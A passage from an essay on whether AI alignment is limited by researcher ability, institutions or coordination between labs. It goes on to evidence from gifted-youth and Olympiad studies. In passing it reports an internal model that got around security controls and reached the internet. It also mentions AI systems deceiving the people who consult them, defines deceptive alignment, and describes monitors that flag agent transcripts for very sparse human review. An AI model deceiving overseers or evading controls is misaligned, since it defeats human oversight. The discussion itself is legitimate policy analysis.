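Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do any one piece of the work, not all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done that for the iPhone and Cook could not, which would explain why Apple has had no comparable success since. But Jobs was not an engineer, and it is hard to believe he could have designed the phone's radio or processor. Wentworth also said that Boeing's planes are probably far from the best possible. They do fly, though, which was Paulson's point.

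His better answer was that outsourcing usually succeeds because experts can tell when other experts are doing bad work, even if their clients cannot. Placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have some idea of what should work. This is an argument for assembling more experts, since they can check one another. Suppose a proposed solution has a fatal flaw and each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it. If ten reviewers work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.7^10). The gain disappears if they all have the same blind spot, which is a reason to recruit people with different training.

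Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, pointed out that some things are hard to make but easy to judge. Kennedy could tell whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back without understanding rockets. He could have offered a large prize for doing it, if contractors believed he would pay and were able to do the job. Louis XV had plenty of money but could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody at the time had a standard method for testing whether a treatment worked.

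These examples differ in how much a buyer without expertise can see.

| Example | What the buyer can check | What the buyer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Whether it makes calls and is easy to use | Little that matters to the buyer |
| Airliner | Whether it flies, and how much fuel it burns | Rare faults that take experts to find |
| Smallpox treatment in the 1760s | Whether a patient recovers | Whether the treatment was the reason |
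| Alignment of a superintelligence | How weaker systems behave in tests | Whether a far more capable system will behave the same way |

The iPhone is the easiest case for pooling expertise, because specialists can divide the work, customers can judge the result and the company can improve the phone the next year. Airliners are a harder case. Boeing's 737 Max had passed certification, but two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and no passenger could have foreseen the fault. Investigators traced it and Boeing corrected it. Airlines can trust new planes largely because engineers have been learning from such failures for a century. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can gain that kind of experience with a superintelligence.

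Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Wentworth's argument also counts against doing the work oneself, since people who can't recognise a good idea won't recognise their own either. Wentworth replied that people who work on a problem gradually learn to judge solutions to it, whereas those who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid its hard parts.

In a later review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended the principle that ideas are easier to check than to invent. If that principle were mostly false, she wrote, someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. She doubts we live in such a world, but she would still proceed one step at a time. She also worries that an AI might deceive the people who consult it. That danger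 is much smaller with a hired mathematician, who will usually tell you if the seven lines are impossible.

A foundation that wants to recruit outsiders needs people who understand alignment well enough to judge the results. Even a few can teach newcomers to judge results too. Without any, the foundation could fund clever work that doesn't help with alignment and have no way of finding out.

### Would they come, and would it help?

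Yudkowsky has said MIRI would certainly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about making an offer, advisers told him that money can't get people at that level to work on something that doesn't interest them. MIRI had already found that offering money did not work well with university professors.

Counterexamples include the mathematician Abhinav Kumar, who left a post at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and four Fields medallists who were hired by the Chinese company Huawei. Colbourn acknowledges that the four kept working on topics close to their earlier research, so Huawei may have paid for mathematics they wanted to do anyway. He suggests that even people with no interest in luxury might want money to found an institute or fund other people's research, and that a university could receive a separate $5 million for lending out a top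 mathematician.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection, which Colbourn quotes, is that such people might come and still achieve little. We can identify them as geniuses because they work in fields where anyone competent can quickly tell good results from bad. They may not do as well without that feedback, and they may not know where the real difficulties of alignment lie. One commenter also disputes the choice of mathematician, preferring Peter Scholze to Tao because Scholze has built his career on bringing order to areas of mathematics that lacked it, which sounds more like what alignment needs.

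Highly paid newcomers could also produce impressive but irrelevant papers that everyone else feels obliged to read, or decide that building AI is more fun than making it safe. Colbourn says this could defeat the whole idea, but he thinks someone should at least test it.

Nobody took up Colbourn's idea, so Yudkowsky's prediction that the money would be wasted remains untested. Colbourn approached people and organisations privately before publishing, but found nobody willing. He later said that the main funders of AI safety knew about the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat. By 2024 he had lost confidence in it himself and preferred a campaign to pause AI.

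The closest thing to a trial is the case of Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing. Early in 2022 he wrote that he would need a technical problem that hooked him before he would work on alignment. Commenters on his blog then asked what it would take, Jan Leike of OpenAI made him a serious offer, and that summer Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI. Colbourn concludes that a serious offer was apparently all it took. But Aaronson had known about alignment for years, so he was unusually easy to persuade.

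He ended up staying for about two years. His best-known project there was a way to watermark text written by an AI. The system uses a secret key to choose among the likely next words, so anyone with the key can later detect a statistical trace that ordinary readers don't notice. OpenAI built a prototype but did not put it into ChatGPT. The idea was ingenious and made good use of his expertise. The problem was also clearly defined and solutions to it could be tested quickly, and the watermark was meant to expose things like cheating and propaganda, not to make a superintelligence safe. One person's experience can't settle much, but this is roughly what we would expect if Yudkowsky's objection were right.

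In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute took a broader approach by opening the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment and invites applications from fields such as economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation. The researchers apply because they are interested, so the institute doesn't have to persuade one reluctant star researcher. It is too early to tell how much their work will help.

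### How many people work on AI safety

The 2025 estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff comes from a list of organisations whose websites the compiler visited one by one. It leaves out academics who work on safety in departments with other names, and some of its figures are too low. For example, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. The estimate also overcounts in places, since some of the groups it includes spend much of their time on other topics.

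The number of technical AI safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. A commenter guessed that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the field even as their numbers rise. At the midpoint of that guess, 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about a tenth each year.

The field has many applicants. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations struggle to absorb these people because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. If, say, 120 of the 600 technical staff could each take on three newcomers, there would be room for 360. Hiring managers therefore choose only people who can already work without much help.

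This is a serious problem for the plan to fund doctoral students in bulk, since they need the most supervision. Experienced scientists from other fields might relieve the shortage better than students or Fields medallists, if they learn enough about alignment to tell good work from bad. Some of them could manage researchers instead of doing the research themselves, because a good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

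## The case that coordination and institutions are the constraint

Some people think that faults in how the field runs itself, such as a shortage of supervisors, hold alignment back more than any lack of talent. They often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that enough able people exist but work on other things. The second is that the field organises, funds and reviews its researchers badly. The third is that companies and states can't agree to give safety research enough time. Each could be true without the others. For example, a well-run field could still be tiny, and a large, well-run field could still run out of time because a rival laboratory refused to wait.

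### Talent that works on other things

In 2023, Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone was working on alignment. OpenAI then had about 400 people, roughly seven of them on its scalable alignment team, which studied how to control systems too capable for people to supervise. He thought the company would have liked to hire more people but could not find many great researchers who focused on the problem.

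Those figures are now out of date, and AI companies have begun to move their own staff into safety work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic spent the autumn transferring dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is transferring more than 100 others. That second group alone is more than a sixth the size of the whole field in 2025, which was estimated at 600 technical staff. This shift took months and did not require anyone to become more intelligent.

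The transfers are good evidence that capable people were available but working on other things. They are weaker evidence that those people will solve alignment, since a company's safety work also includes other tasks, such as protecting its models from theft. Transfers also don't address Aschenbrenner's complaint that most existing alignment researchers were doing abstract theory or work only vaguely related to the core difficulty. If newcomers drift towards the same topics, the field will grow but still neglect that difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that researchers avoid the hard parts because they can't make progress on them. If so, what looks like misallocation is partly a lack of ability.

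### Organisation, funding and review

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes the most direct case that institutions matter more than intelligence, though it is about the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. What it calls the "big" version of this plan assumes that only a lack of capability limits alignment research, so safety work will speed up by itself as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have gone on to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper calls this a critical error, because useful progress depends on removing structural barriers and building institutional capacity.

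Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 alignment results a month and an organisation can properly assess 20. After a year it will have assessed 240 of 12,000. If the systems were ten times as productive, it would still have assessed 240, unless it had also learned to assess faster. As in the first toy model, the scarcest input, here assessment, limits the output. If building the capacity to assess results takes years, a critical period of 6 to 12 months is too short, however able the systems are.

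Company disclosures suggest that human review is already scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what AI companies have disclosed about handing their research over to AI agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These checks look for harmful behaviour, which is different from scientific review of alignment results, and a small sample can be enough if the filters before it are good, though those filters are also AI systems.

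Computing power is another input that institutions allocate. A contributor to the discussion *why would ai companies use human level ai to do alignment* quoted Anthropic researchers who thought that finding all the features in one of their models (the internal patterns that correspond to concepts) would take much more computing with their current method than training the model had. A cleverer researcher might find a method that needs less, but until then someone has to decide whether to use the computers for this work or for the next product.

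David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, agrees that carrying out experiments is no longer the main difficulty, because AI is rapidly taking that over. He thinks the remaining bottleneck is formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, and the strategic judgement to decide which questions matter. For example, researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only so that its developers will trust it. Someone has to define this precisely enough to build a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he was considering explicitly lacked precise questions. He expected AI to help by suggesting candidate questions, perhaps doubling researchers' productivity, but did not expect a larger change within 18 months. He admits that his quantitative evidence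 is thin.

If Africa is right, alignment needs more of a particular kind of thinking, and better funding or more reviewers would help only indirectly. His remedy is still partly institutional, because he wants funders to stop paying people who mainly run experiments and instead back senior researchers with good judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) fits his account because its results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure.

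Institutions may also be weak because progress is hard to verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* attributes the difficulty of automating alignment to tasks that are hard to supervise, and a commenter in another discussion argued that work on a problem is hard to fund or manage well if nobody can evaluate progress on it. If so, reform would help most where people can already judge the work but the institution doesn't use their judgement.

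The argument about AI partly applies to human researchers. The case for enhancement also assumes that abler researchers will mean more progress, but enhanced people would need computers, access to the most advanced models and someone willing to act on their findings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of this, since they expect the usual problems of conflicting incentives in any group that builds a superintelligence.

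But the barriers would be lower for enhanced researchers than for AI agents. AI agents arrive by the tens of thousands within months, while enhanced researchers would take decades to grow up, which gives institutions time to prepare. There would also be fewer of them, so others would have less to read, and they could help with the reviewing. The argument applies better to a plan to recruit hundreds of students at once, because the field already lacks people to supervise them.

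### Time for safety research

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, though they did not ask for an immediate one.

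Competition can keep everyone racing even when nobody wants to. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and each gives the outcomes these invented scores.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 8 | 0 |
| The company races | 9 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores higher by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 3, although both would prefer 8. Making the two chief executives cleverer would not help, because neither has made a mistake. Something has to change the scores, such as a law that punishes racing.

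Now suppose that both leaders come to see racing alone as so dangerous that they score it 6 instead of 9. Slowing down is then the better choice if the rival does it too. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, the company should slow down when

8p > 6p + 3(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 60%. The leaders no longer need a punishment, but they do need good reason to believe each other. Benson-Tilsen's hope that smarter people would see the danger more clearly is, in effect, a hope of moving from the first set of scores to the second. That would help, but it would not supply the trust.

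Company leaders now talk as if they were in the second situation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. The four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed one within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). OpenAI later said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

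Governments did not supply the missing trust. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump, whose administration does not want to lose its lead over China. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

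The companies did slow down somewhat on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to make later models more capable.

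So at least one company can slow down alone. But Anthropic wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days it has adopted itself. We would expect that gap if competition limited how cautious a company can be, though Anthropic also describes the 14 days as a first experiment.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can learn much from any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see training begin, and the company decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. It released products as usual, including new models ten days before its shares began trading. The post does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities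 law therefore provided a little of the assurance that a safety regulator might provide. Even a sincere pause does not raise p in the calculation above if rivals can't see it.

Competition also erodes the capacity to review research. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a company removed the people and the rest of the session took as long as before, the work would finish five times as fast. As AI does more of the process, each remaining human check slows the work more, and it becomes harder for one company to keep checks that its rivals drop. A laboratory may therefore have poor review because it has no agreement with its rivals to keep these checks, even if its managers know how to improve review.

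How much time would be enough is a separate question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. On that view, some extra months for testing and security could greatly reduce the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi replies that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that Anthropic's best practices remain woefully inadequate. If he is right, even full adoption of Amodei's programme would leave alignment unsolved.

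### A halt comes first for MIRI too

Yudkowsky and Soares want a shutdown to come before enhancement, and a shutdown requires coordination. They tell readers who dislike enhancement that both sides can still cooperate on stopping superintelligence and argue about the rest once the immediate danger has passed.

Those who blame coordination and those who favour enhancement can agree that the first step is for companies and governments to restrain AI development together, but they disagree about how far to go. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable and wants to slow to a pace at which developers can proceed safely. The two groups disagree completely about how to use the time gained. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it mainly to produce abler researchers, while people who think time and organisation are the constraint would give it to existing researchers.

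This order affects what counts as a bottleneck today. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a halt long enough for enhanced people to grow up and do their work, and that they would raise the chance of solving alignment during such a halt by 20 percentage points. Enhancement then adds one percentage point to the overall chance of solving alignment (0.05 × 0.2). If the chance of the halt were 50%, it would add ten. The value of enhancement depends on coordination, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's account coordination is the more urgent constraint. They would reply that a halt also loses much of its value if nobody ever becomes able to use it to solve alignment.

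### Does better coordination need smarter people?

The main objection is that designing better institutions is itself a hard intellectual problem. If the world's institutions are bad, that may be because nobody is clever enough to design good ones, which would make intelligence the bottleneck.

The employees' statement gives this some support, since it says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To set the thresholds, the company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Rival companies would have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data. They would also have to decide how much danger a given score implies, which can't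 be determined from perplexity alone. These details are difficult, and very able people would help to work them out.

Those who blame incentives answer that many known reforms go unadopted. Most of what Amodei asks of Congress is familiar from other industries: risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside companies and officials who can block an unsafe product. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people do not tolerate crashes by commercial airlines but do tolerate significant failures of AI. People can notice this difference without a new theory of institutions, and banks kept their bad password rules even though they did not lack a theory.

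Eleven weeks is too short to prove that Congress will not act, and Amodei had already warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. But opponents have so far objected largely to who would bear the costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance and small firms can't. Amodei already limits his proposals to companies at or near the frontier, and a better-drafted law might meet part of Sacks's objection, but a government that puts its lead over China first may still reject it.

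Changing people's incentives is also a design problem, but people of ordinary ability have sometimes solved it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made staying out of the treaty expensive by barring trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Manufacturers could also develop substitutes and keep selling refrigerators, an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. Amodei describes a more modest method, which is to ask new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Zvi likes this but worries that recruits may exaggerate to fit in.

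The rejoinder shows that coordination takes thought, but not that it takes more thought than anyone alive is capable of, which the case for enhancement requires. One commenter on a plan to improve collective intelligence took the opposite view, writing that a handful of the most sensible 1% of people, put on a desert island with all the supercomputers and code, would easily avoid building an AI that destroyed them. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, enough people already understand the danger and lack a way to make thousands of others act on it.

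### Evidence that could decide between them

Anthropic's staff transfers can help test the claim that talent is in the wrong place. If, within a few years, people who used to train models produce alignment results that specialists from different schools of thought find valuable, then many such people were being wasted elsewhere. If they only improve security and monitoring, that would be useful but would not settle the question.

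Testing whether organisation matters requires changing the rules while keeping the researchers the same, as sometimes happens in other sciences when funding or access to materials changes. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) compared better institutions with additional intelligence in groups of AI agents. Better institutions helped more when they repaired a structural fault that capability alone did not remove. Some of the advantage disappeared when more capable models could do the institution's job themselves, and penalties had no effect when violations were invisible. Several of the test settings were artificial, and the study does not claim that AI agents think like people. But the result suggests that whether institutions or intelligence matters more can change as a group's members become more capable.

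A halt much longer than six weeks would be the best test of whether time is the constraint. If today's researchers had ten years, ample computing power and full access to models, and still could not state the central questions precisely, Yudkowsky and Soares would look right about ability. A solution that survived hostile review by people with different assumptions would be strong evidence against their view.

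Looking at why negotiations fail would help test the rejoinder. Sometimes the parties want an agreement but nobody can find a workable way to verify it, and cleverer designers would help. At other times a workable draft exists, but someone with power gains by refusing to sign. If governments responded to a serious accident by quickly passing rules they had left pending for years, that would show they had lacked a motive more than a new idea.

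## How much individual ability matters among top researchers

The case for enhancing intelligence assumes that more able people would make discoveries that today's ablest researchers cannot. Nobody can test that directly, but ability varies a good deal even within the top 1%, so psychologists and economists can check whether the more able people in that group discover more. There would be little point in raising ability further if it stopped mattering somewhere above the level of an ordinary scientist. But if discovery keeps rising with ability as far as anyone can measure, there is still a case for enhancement, and for recruiting the ablest people who already exist.

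### Very able children, decades later

Much of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, by its later directors Lubinski and Benbow (2006), describes the method. Ordinary school tests can't separate very able children, because nearly all score close to the maximum. Stanley therefore took 12- and 13-year-olds who had done very well on a school test and gave them the SAT, the American college entrance exam, four or five years early. Few had studied algebra, so the mathematics section tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

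The first cohort was roughly the top 1 in 100 for ability, the second the top 1 in 200 and the third the top 1 in 10,000. By age 33, about 25% of the first cohort had a doctorate (including law and medical degrees), compared with over 30% of the second and over 50% of those in the third with very high mathematics scores. About 1% of Americans have a doctorate. On a normal curve, the cutoffs for the second and third cohorts are about 17 IQ points apart.

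The researchers also recruited the cohorts at different times over about ten years, the first mainly around Baltimore and the third from the whole country, so members of the third may have had better opportunities. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) addressed this by comparing children within the same cohort. The study followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1% for 20 years. At about 13, the bottom quarter had averaged 455 out of 800 on the mathematics section and the top quarter 620. The top quarter later had more doctorates, more patents, higher incomes and more tenured posts at the top 50 American universities.

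High scorers are more likely to get a doctorate, but that doesn't fully explain why they publish more. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. At each level of degree (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

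Other explanations are harder to rule out. Some children had richer parents, better schools or more interest in mathematics, all of which could improve both their early scores and their later careers. SMPY also offered its participants fast-paced courses, and the highest scorers may have benefited most from them. Families volunteered for the tests, which could have skewed the sample, but *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that researchers have found similar patterns in random samples of gifted people.

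*When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) compared two groups from roughly the top 1 in 10,000 in ability. In the SMPY group, 44% had earned doctorates, 15% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities. Duke University had independently identified 259 children of about the same ability. By the age of 40, 37% of them had earned doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities.

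The last figure is surprisingly low. Four decades after the test, 4.1% of SMPY's first two cohorts, which had much lower cutoffs, had tenure at a major research university (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*). The comparison is rough because those people were older and the two papers may not count the same universities. Many of the ablest also went into law, medicine or business. Still, a difference in ability of this size does not seem to make an academic career many times more likely.

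Lubinski and Benbow also followed students who were starting doctorates at leading American science departments. Ten years later, 26.6% of the students held a patent, compared with 19.0% of people who had been in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics as children. Admissions committees had chosen the students partly for interest, commitment and past work, and some of the students were in fields where patents are common. Lubinski and Benbow agree that outstanding scientific expertise takes much more than ability, including a willingness to work very long hours.

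These averages can also hide individuals who matter a great deal. Terence Tao, one of the SMPY children, won a Fields Medal at 31, but he counts as just one tenured professor in a table of percentages.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allow a finer comparison of ability at the top. Each country can send up to six high-school students, who try to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 through databases of mathematics doctorates and publications. It estimated the effect of a higher score while controlling for each participant's country and year of competition.

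The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11. The last column below converts the gain per point into the gain for one SD.

| Outcome | Average participant | Gain per extra point | Gain for 11 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 11 percentage points |
| Mathematics publications | About 3 | 2.6% | About 33% |
| Citations | About 34 | 4.3% | About 60% |
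| Invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points | 0.33 percentage points |

Contestants who score 11 points higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are 50% more likely to earn a doctorate and roughly twice as likely to give an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, one of the main honours in mathematics. The ability the IMO measures therefore seems to matter more for exceptional work than for routine work. Agarwal and Gaule also found that points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

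Among people with doctorates in mathematics, a gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the ten best departments. This ratio depends on very few people, since 0.2% of 4,710 is about nine. Fields medallists must also be under 40 or have only just turned 40, which favours people who develop early.

A broader study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), checked the winners of 126 scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023 against lists of competitors in the mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology Olympiads. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 people with a first degree from Caltech, the most successful university. A later version (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) put the rate for gold medallists at 3 in 100, about 1.7 times the earlier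 figure, so both figures are approximate. Agarwal and Gaule have an interest in the result because they belong to the Global Talent Fund, which supports young people like these competitors.

The link varies widely between sciences. Of the prizes that went to Olympiad competitors, IMO participants won 82%. They won more prizes outside mathematics than physics or informatics competitors won in any field. Chemistry competitors won one prize and biology competitors none. Biology Olympiads may test knowledge that most future biologists will acquire anyway, or laboratory science may depend more on equipment, patience and luck. Either way, findings about mathematicians may not apply to other researchers.

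Training also affects the scores. Lee's *From Medals to Momentum* found that 90% of the countries in the top third of the IMO rankings were still there 20 years later, but a few countries, including France and Italy, rose from the middle of the rankings. Their populations can't have become much more able in 20 years, so better preparation is the more likely reason. A good result might also itself help a student, by raising her confidence or getting her into a better university, but Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test for this directly.

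Competitions are also not much like research. Competitors know that every problem has a solution and that they should be able to find it within hours, without books or colleagues. Alignment researchers often don't know whether they are asking the right question or whether it has an answer, and the IMO doesn't test how people cope with that. Goro Shimura, whose ideas helped lead to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, thought that young people who were serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the IMO, according to *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*. His advice is compatible with the figures, because students who skip the competition keep whatever ability would have won them a medal.

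### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

Many psychologists have believed the threshold hypothesis, that creativity rises with intelligence only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of about 120. In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote in a letter to *Science* that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores were likely to have more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow replied that their data falsified the idea, and SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) includes the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

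The threshold hypothesis seems to have started as a misreading. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who said that a high IQ was almost necessary for creativity but did not guarantee it. On this view, nearly all people with low IQs are uncreative, while people with high IQs range from uncreative to very creative. Average creativity can still rise steadily with IQ in this pattern, whereas a threshold would require the rise to stop, or at least slow, above some IQ. Guilford looked for such a break himself and did not find one.

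Weiss and colleagues looked for an IQ threshold above which intelligence and creativity are less correlated. They found none in two samples, of 456 and 438 people, using three statistical methods that did not require choosing a cutoff in advance. Earlier researchers had often split their samples at an IQ of 120 and compared the correlations on each side, which can easily produce a threshold by accident. But all this work measures creativity with tests, such as asking people to think of unusual uses for a brick, and doing well on those is very different from making a discovery.

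Studies generally find a weak link between intelligence and real achievement. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) in which the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science was 0.19. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring 0.19 gives 0.036, so ability statistically accounts for less than 4% of the variation in achievement.

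In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them through their lives. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two children he had tested and turned away did, the physicists Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. Lubinski and Benbow blame Terman's test, which was mostly verbal. They say a test of mathematical reasoning, which neither man was given, would undoubtedly have identified both.

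Wai and Brown think the figure of 0.19 is too low, because most of the studies behind it asked people to report their own achievements on one questionnaire and the meta-analysis left out gifted samples. Wai co-wrote the 2005 SMPY study, so he isn't neutral, but both faults are real. Any study of people already selected for ability has a further problem.

#### Restriction of range

Nearly everyone who becomes a scientist has passed a series of exams. Agarwal and Gaule mention a report that physicists with doctorates have an average IQ of around 140. IQs vary little within such a group, so they can't explain much of the variation in success, even if each additional point helps as much as it does in other groups. This is called restriction of range.

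Suppose that the correlation between IQ and achievement in the whole population is ρ, and that selection cuts the SD of IQ to a fraction u of its normal value. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation within the selected group is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If the correlation between IQ and achievement is 0.5 in the population (ρ), and the SD of IQ is 15 points in the population but 6 among scientists (u = 0.4), then the correlation among the scientists (r) is about 0.23. IQ would account for 25% of the variation in achievement in the population but only about 5% among the scientists. Yet a 15-point increase in IQ would raise a scientist's achievement as much as anyone else's.

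University admissions can reduce the correlation further. Suppose a department scores applicants out of 10 for ability and for persistence, and admits those with a total of at least 15. An applicant who scores 6 for ability needs at least 9 for persistence, while one who scores 10 for ability needs only 5. The less able students who get in are therefore unusually persistent. If both traits help equally in research, ability may seem to make hardly any difference within the department, even though every student would do better with more of it.

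A strong effect can also look weak because great achievement is rare. In Finland, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared men's scores on an army entrance test with their later inventions. Agarwal and Gaule call the correlation between visuospatial IQ and inventing "relatively weak". But Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang report from the same research that being in the top 10% for IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, when the average chance was 1%.

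Both descriptions can be right. If the top tenth each have a 3.25% chance of inventing something and everyone else has a 0.75% chance, the overall chance is 1% and the top tenth are more than four times as likely to invent. But the correlation between being in the top tenth and being an inventor would be only about 0.08, because nearly 97% of the top tenth would invent nothing. Knowing who is in the top tenth would be very useful to a funder choosing which thousand people to support, but nearly useless for predicting whether a particular person will succeed.

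The weak correlation between scientists' IQs and their success could hide a strong effect of ability, but we would also expect it if ability stopped mattering above an IQ of 120. The SMPY and Olympiad studies are more informative because they compare people who are all well above that supposed threshold and whose measured abilities differ enough to reveal an effect. Both found that the more able people went on to achieve more.

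A threshold at 120 therefore looks wrong, at least in mathematics and the more mathematical sciences. Benefits could still level off higher up. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% would miss a plateau near the very top, and the tenure figures for the top 1 in 10,000 are a reason not to be too confident that benefits keep rising.

### Equally able people who produce less

Agarwal and Gaule's other finding favours people who want to find and place existing talent. They compared Olympiad participants with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to get one from a top department. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. (The publication figure is really a difference in logarithms, which converts to about 29%.)

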